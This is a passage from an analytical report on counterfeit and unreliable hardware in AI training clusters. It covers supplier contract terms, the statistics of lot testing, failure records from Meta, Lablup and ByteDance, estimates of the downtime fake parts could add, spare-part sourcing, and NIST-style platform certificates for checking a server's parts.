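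These rules only work if each company passes them on to its own suppliers, as the US defense clause on counterfeits requires. Defense company L3Harris' *Procurement Quality Requirements (Q Clauses)* (2026) includes standard terms for auditing a supplier's manufacturing and inspecting goods before shipment. A hyperscaler buys enough to demand similar terms from a power supply maker such as Delta, which can demand them from the firm that makes its fan boards. Enforcement gets harder with each tier, since an auditor may visit Delta every year and never visit the fan board maker.

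The Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA) wants companies to stop buying from brokers altogether. Read's *ECIA Calls on Industry to Uphold Authorized Channel Standards* quotes ECIA president David Loftus as saying there was "no acceptable compromise on this point." The association's members have agreed to support the authorized channel, so they would gain business from such a rule, but buying only from authorized sellers would also have kept out the Shenzhen ring's chips. However, a supplier under deadline pressure, such as a neocloud, may break an absolute rule and hide the violation. A better contract would forbid brokers by default but let the supplier ask for an exception, with the customer deciding which tests the parts must pass.

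A lab can require a neocloud to give advance notice of a new part or seller, and such notice is useful here too. Many contracts already require notice when a manufacturer changes a component or moves production to another factory, but a purchasing clerk who finds the usual transistor at a new broker may not think anything has changed.

### Testing a lot and inspecting a rack

Lot testing means checking a sample from each batch of parts before the factory uses them, but a small sample can establish little. In an example from Electronics Cooling's *Statistics Corner* (2025), engineers put 25 chips of one type through 3,600 cycles of heating and cooling to see whether tiny metal growths called tin whiskers would form. None formed, but this demonstrated a reliability of only about 92% at 90% confidence.

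The figure fits a formula that starts by treating every possible reliability as equally likely. If R is the reliability, C the confidence and N the number of samples with no failures, then:

R = (1 − C)^(1/(N + 1))

Testing 25 samples without a failure demonstrates a reliability of about 91.5% (0.1^(1/26)) at 90% confidence. Demonstrating 99.9% would take about 2,300 samples without a failure. A factory can run a quick electrical test on that many chips, but it can't put that many from every delivery through thousands of heating cycles. As with refurbished memory chips, a small sample can also miss a few fakes mixed into genuine stock.

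The choice of test matters as much as the number of parts tested. In ERAI's 2025 data, 24% of suspected counterfeits had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. Akhoundov concludes that almost a quarter would escape detection if buyers relied on electrical tests alone. Of the parts with a reported electrical result, two-thirds passed. Laboratories therefore also look for signs of resurfacing, wipe the markings with solvent, take X-rays and open a few packages to examine the chip inside. A used but genuine chip would probably look right when opened, so its resurfaced case or worn contacts might be the only clue.

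By the time the rack reaches the hyperscaler, most of these tests are impractical. The suspect chip is one of hundreds in a closed power supply, and opening the supply may void its warranty. The chip's printed marking would look right anyway, because the forger changed it. A heavy-load test would catch a supply that is already failing, but a weak part can easily survive a few days of testing. The supply can report its serial number, temperature and voltage, all of which may be normal, but it has no record of who sold the transistors to its manufacturer.

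A hyperscaler could take apart a few power supplies from each delivery, which would at least discourage careless purchasing. Factory records are more useful. In the Shenzhen case, officials began working with international suppliers to trace the affected batches. If a power supply maker has recorded which reel of chips went into which serial numbers, it can tell its customers exactly which units to replace. Otherwise, customers have to replace every unit from that period or wait for the bad ones to fail.

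## Spare parts and repairs in a running cluster

A large training cluster breaks down many times a day, so technicians keep opening machines that have already passed acceptance testing. GPUs cause many of these breakdowns and are the hardest parts to fake. Drives, power supplies and plug-in memory are easier to fake, but they stop so few training runs that even a fair number of counterfeits would probably add little downtime. The bigger problem is that a repair can put a part of unknown origin into a machine whose original parts were well documented.

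### What interrupted Llama 3

The best-known public record is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The job was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
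| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| High-bandwidth memory in the GPU package | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Memory on the GPU chip itself | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
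| GPU cooling contact or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 0.7% |
| Power supply | 3 | 0.7% |
| Server chassis | 2 | 0.5% |
| Expansion board | 2 | 0.5% |
| Software dependency | 2 | 0.5% |
| Host processor | 2 | 0.5% |
| Plug-in memory | 2 | 0.5% |

The shares above are calculated from the counts. Meta's table gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its count of 148, and its total of 58.7% for all GPU problems should be 64.0%. Drives, power supplies and plug-in memory together caused only eight interruptions, or about 2%. The GPUs still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the failures, and only three required significant intervention by engineers.

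### What has changed since 2024

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 678 unexpected interruptions, a rate of 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs.

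Comparing clusters of different sizes requires a common unit, such as the GPU-day (one GPU running for one day). The Llama 3 record covers 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, or 884,736 GPU-days. The rate for the later Meta job assumes the usual eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | Failures counted | Per 1,000 GPU-days | In proportion, for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 419 | 0.47 | 47 a day |
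| Meta, later job | 678 | 0.29 | 29 a day |
| Lablup, B200 | 17 | 0.61 | 61 a day |

Meta's overall interruption rate fell by about 40%. Faulty GPU processors now cause 7% of interruptions, down from 35%, because Meta fixed particular problems and isolates malfunctioning GPUs faster. High-bandwidth memory is now the largest cause, at 23%, although its failures per GPU-day fell by about a fifth.

Interruptions that Meta attributes to solid-state drives nearly quadrupled per GPU-day. Another 18% of all interruptions were in the PCIe devices category, which includes drives and GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of the drive failures to a firmware bug that left drives unable to save new data. Nothing suggests that these drives were counterfeit. A firmware bug can affect every genuine drive of the same model, so it can do more damage than a few counterfeits.

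Failures may increase faster than cluster size. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, compared with the 29 expected if failures rose in proportion to size. The larger network might explain some of the difference. If all the GPUs have to stop for ten minutes after each failure, only 44% of the time is left for training. Meta divided the GPUs into groups that each train a copy of the model, so that most can continue while one group restarts. This raised the figure to 80%.

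Because the Blackwell evidence covers only 17 failures, chance alone could put the true rate for 100,000 GPUs anywhere from about 36 to 98 a day. The most common faults Lablup identified were in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, with five cases. But Lablup mostly relied on error codes from the GPU driver, which don't cover network cards or optical cables. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another recent training project, also lists NVLink faults, mostly from failed switch chips. Power problems crashed individual machines and several times made the entire fleet unusable. These could have started in the building's electrical system as easily as in a server's power supply.

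ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published much larger counts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months of training jobs, of which only 47 were disk faults. However, the paper sorts incidents by symptom, and a broken part or a programmer's mistake can cause the same symptom. It also doesn't give the total number of GPUs, so readers can't calculate a rate per GPU-day.

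### How many interruptions fake parts could add

If a 100,000-GPU cluster failed at the same rate as one of Meta's two jobs, its daily interruptions would divide up roughly like this:

| Source of interruption | At the Llama 3 rate | At the later job's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, including silent errors | 30.3 | 10.6 |
| Drives, power supplies and plug-in memory | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 16.2 | 16.8 |
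| Total | 47.4 | 28.8 |

The PCIe category is under "everything else", because Meta's counts don't show how many of those devices were drives. The later job also has no separate count for power supplies.

Now suppose that 5% of the drives, power supplies and memory modules are counterfeit and fail five times as often as genuine ones. Let b be the daily interruptions from these parts when all are genuine, p the counterfeit share, and k how many times as often a counterfeit fails. Then:

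added interruptions per day = b × p × (k − 1)

At the Llama 3 rate, this gives 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.18 extra interruptions a day. That would be one every five or six days, on top of the 47 interruptions the cluster would already have each day. At the later job's rate, there would be about one extra interruption every four days.

If 20% of the parts were counterfeit and failed ten times as often as genuine ones, they would add between 1.6 and 2.4 interruptions a day. If every failed PCIe device was a drive, they would add nearly 12 a day, an increase of about 40%. That figure is an upper limit, since some of the devices were GPUs. Nobody has reported a cluster with anywhere near 20% counterfeit parts.

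Counterfeit accelerators would do far more damage, but they would be much harder for a forger to supply. If 5% of the cluster's accelerators were counterfeit and failed five times as often as genuine ones, they would add about six interruptions a day at the Llama 3 rate.

Even a rare interruption is expensive, because ten idle minutes on 100,000 GPUs waste nearly 17,000 GPU-hours, worth about $120,000 at the late-November rental price of a B300 in the United States. An operator that saved a few hundred dollars on a drive could lose more than that the first time the drive stopped a run. On the 5% assumption, though, the loss would average only about $22,000 a day, for a cluster that would cost more than $17 million a day to rent.

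The calculation assumes that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, that Meta's own parts were genuine, and that fakes fail independently. The last assumption is the weakest, because parts from a bad batch may fail together. The Llama 3 rate for this group is based on only eight events, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

These counts don't include slow machines. A worn part can keep the other GPUs waiting without stopping the job. Lablup cites Wu and colleagues, who found that 59% of large jobs had a component that slowed them down. It also cites Lin and colleagues, who blamed most slowdowns on unevenly divided work and pauses in the software, so bad hardware probably explains only some slowdowns.

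### Interruptions and replaced parts

One bad part can cause many interruptions, so the number of interruptions is a poor guide to how many parts a cluster needs. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators kept a server out of a job.

More often, a part fails without interrupting training, because the cluster has spare power supplies and redundant storage. If a cluster of 12,500 eight-GPU servers had eight drives per server and 1.5% of drives failed each year, technicians would replace 1,500 drives a year, or about four a day. At the Llama 3 rate, a drive would stop the training run only once every three days.

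Each time the operator sources a replacement part, it could receive a counterfeit. Interruptions that don't require a new part add downtime but not this risk.

### From a failed machine to a new part

ByteDance's diagnostic software checks each machine's network connections, GPUs and operating system every few seconds. If a GPU disappears or a disk fails, the software stops the job and removes the machine immediately. It waits a little longer on network faults, since a flapping link often recovers by itself. When the cause is unclear, it runs Nvidia's diagnostic program and tests whether the GPUs can exchange data properly, first within each machine and then between neighboring machines.

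Many failures don't involve a bad part. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, removing a machine straight away solved about a third of failures. Restarting the job solved another 23%, and undoing recent code changes solved 9%.

The job usually continues on a standby machine that has already passed its own checks. Wan and colleagues keep enough of these to cover the expected number of simultaneous failures 99% of the time, while Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. Engineers can then examine the suspect machine while training continues. In one case, ByteDance removed six machines to resume a stalled job, and several days of stress testing showed that two of them had defective GPUs.

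Published failure studies mostly follow a failure only until the job is running again. There is little public information about where frontier companies get their spare parts, so we have to infer from ordinary data-center practice how those parts reach the cluster.

When a part fails, a technician replaces it with one from the local stock. The first spares often arrive with the cluster and come from the same seller, so they are about as trustworthy as the original parts. Later orders to restock are usually much smaller, and a company that inspected the factory before buying 100,000 drives may take less care when buying 50 more.

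A failed part under warranty goes back to the maker, which repairs or replaces it. The replacement may be refurbished, so the operator should record its condition. A warranty return can also expose a fake, as it can for an optical module. An AI company may prefer to destroy failed drives rather than let them leave the building. It would then lose this check, but it could still ask the maker to look up the serial number.

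Repairs can be slow. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers, a cluster of 12,500 would have 250 to 625 failures a month. An operator with that many machines waiting for parts would be under pressure to accept whatever a broker could deliver.

When a repaired part comes back, the operator should check that it is the part the maker said it sent, then test it before storing it as a spare. Otherwise, a faulty part could go into the next machine undetected.

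### Where the open market comes in

An open-market part can enter a cluster at several points. The operator or the repair company may buy one when it has no spares and the manufacturer can't deliver. An independent workshop may also replace individual chips on a failed circuit board, which then returns with its old serial number but some different chips.

The risk grows as a system ages. Once the maker stops producing a part, the remaining supply consists of old stock and parts from retired machines. The warranty may also have expired. Many owners then hire a third-party company to maintain the equipment, usually for less than the maker charges. These companies often rely on used parts because new ones are no longer made. Careful companies test the parts and record where they came from, but others may know only which broker supplied them.

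This should matter less for the largest training runs, which mostly use new hardware under warranty, than for older clusters. Higher rents may keep those older clusters in service for longer. Even a new cluster could have storage and management servers that are older than its GPUs.

An operator can get spares more safely by buying several years' worth when a maker announces the end of production, or by saving good parts from its own retired machines, whose history it knows. If it hires a maintenance company, the contract can include the same rules on parts records and approved sellers that a lab can set for a neocloud.

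### Checking a server against its factory parts list

A platform certificate is a digitally signed list of the parts in a computer when it left the factory. The owner's software can compare the list with the machine at delivery and again after each repair. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, demonstrates such lists on laptops and servers from several makers, including a Dell PowerEdge R650 server with a feature called Secured Component Verification.

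1. After assembly, factory software records the server's parts. The server's management controller creates a private key, which it uses to prove its identity.
2. Dell signs a certificate that contains the parts list and is tied to this key, then stores it in the controller.
3. When the server arrives, the buyer's software checks Dell's signature and makes the controller prove that it has the key. Someone who copied the certificate to a different server would fail this step.
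4. The software reads which parts are in the server now and names any that differ from the signed list.

The check needs no internet connection, so it suits a closed data center. According to Dell (2020), the list covers the main circuit board, processors, memory, power supplies, hard drives, network cards, management controller and security chip. A later Dell guide adds PCIe add-on cards, which may include some GPUs.

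The list still leaves out much of what a cluster contains. Neither guide lists cables, optical modules or fans among the parts it covers in ordinary rack servers. The 2020 version also doesn't support InfiniBand. A power supply counts as a single part, so a relabeled transistor inside it wouldn't change the result. Replacing a few chips on a board during a repair wouldn't change it either.

The comparison also depends on the identity data in each part being correct. A memory module with a copied identity chip could match the list. Some drives offer better proof of identity. In NIST's demonstration, Seagate's 18-terabyte Exos X18 hard drives signed a fresh message with a private key, and the matching certificate contained the drive's serial number. Like other forms of attestation, this exposes a copied serial number but not whether the drive has been used before.

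When a technician replaces a memory module, the next check reports an error because the server no longer matches its factory parts list. Boyens and colleagues describe two main remedies. The manufacturer can sign a new list, or the owner can issue a "delta certificate" that records the change and refers back to the original. Over several repairs, the delta certificates form a chain linking the factory list to the server's current parts.

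It is less clear what an ordinary Dell customer can expect. Boyens and colleagues write that Dell's technicians can update the list at the customer's site and have Dell sign it again. But Dell's 2020 guide excludes part replacement, and Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* offers no support for parts added after manufacturing. The technicians may be providing a service outside the standard support terms. A buyer who plans to rely on the feature for years should settle this before ordering. The 2020 guide also excludes servers bought through resellers, whose customers arguably need the check most.

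A new signature proves only that someone approved the change. If a technician installs a counterfeit drive in good faith and the operator signs the updated list, the counterfeit becomes an approved part. The operator should check the seller and invoice before signing. The certificate is more useful for catching changes that nobody approved. If a server reports a different network card and there is no repair on record, the operator should take the server out of service until someone can explain the change.

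NIST's tests give limited evidence of how well this works. In one test, the testers deliberately used another machine's parts list, and in another they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine. The software detected both mismatches, but neither test involved a determined forger. Hyperscalers' custom servers would also need an ODM willing to sign the parts lists. A hyperscaler could make its own list after acceptance testing, but that list would include any fakes that arrived with the server.

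### Silent errors in genuine chips

A server can match its certificate and still calculate wrongly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a processor producing a wrong result without any hardware warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. Genuine chips cause these errors too, because heavy training work can bring out hidden defects in chips that would probably pass the factory's stress tests.

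These faults can be very hard to trace. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighboring numbers out of the 2 trillion in a model suddenly became enormous. Engineers worked out which server had held them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Other investigations took several days. Meta now also repeats identical training steps on a server and checks whether the results differ.

ByteDance narrows the search by repeating a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, it first tests six groups of four. Suppose the error appears in the group containing machines 12 to 15. ByteDance then forms six new groups, and if the error also appears in the one containing machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. This works only if the error recurs in both tests, and some errors are too irregular for that. A worn GPU sold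 as new might well make more silent errors than a new one, but finding such an error would not show where the GPU came from.
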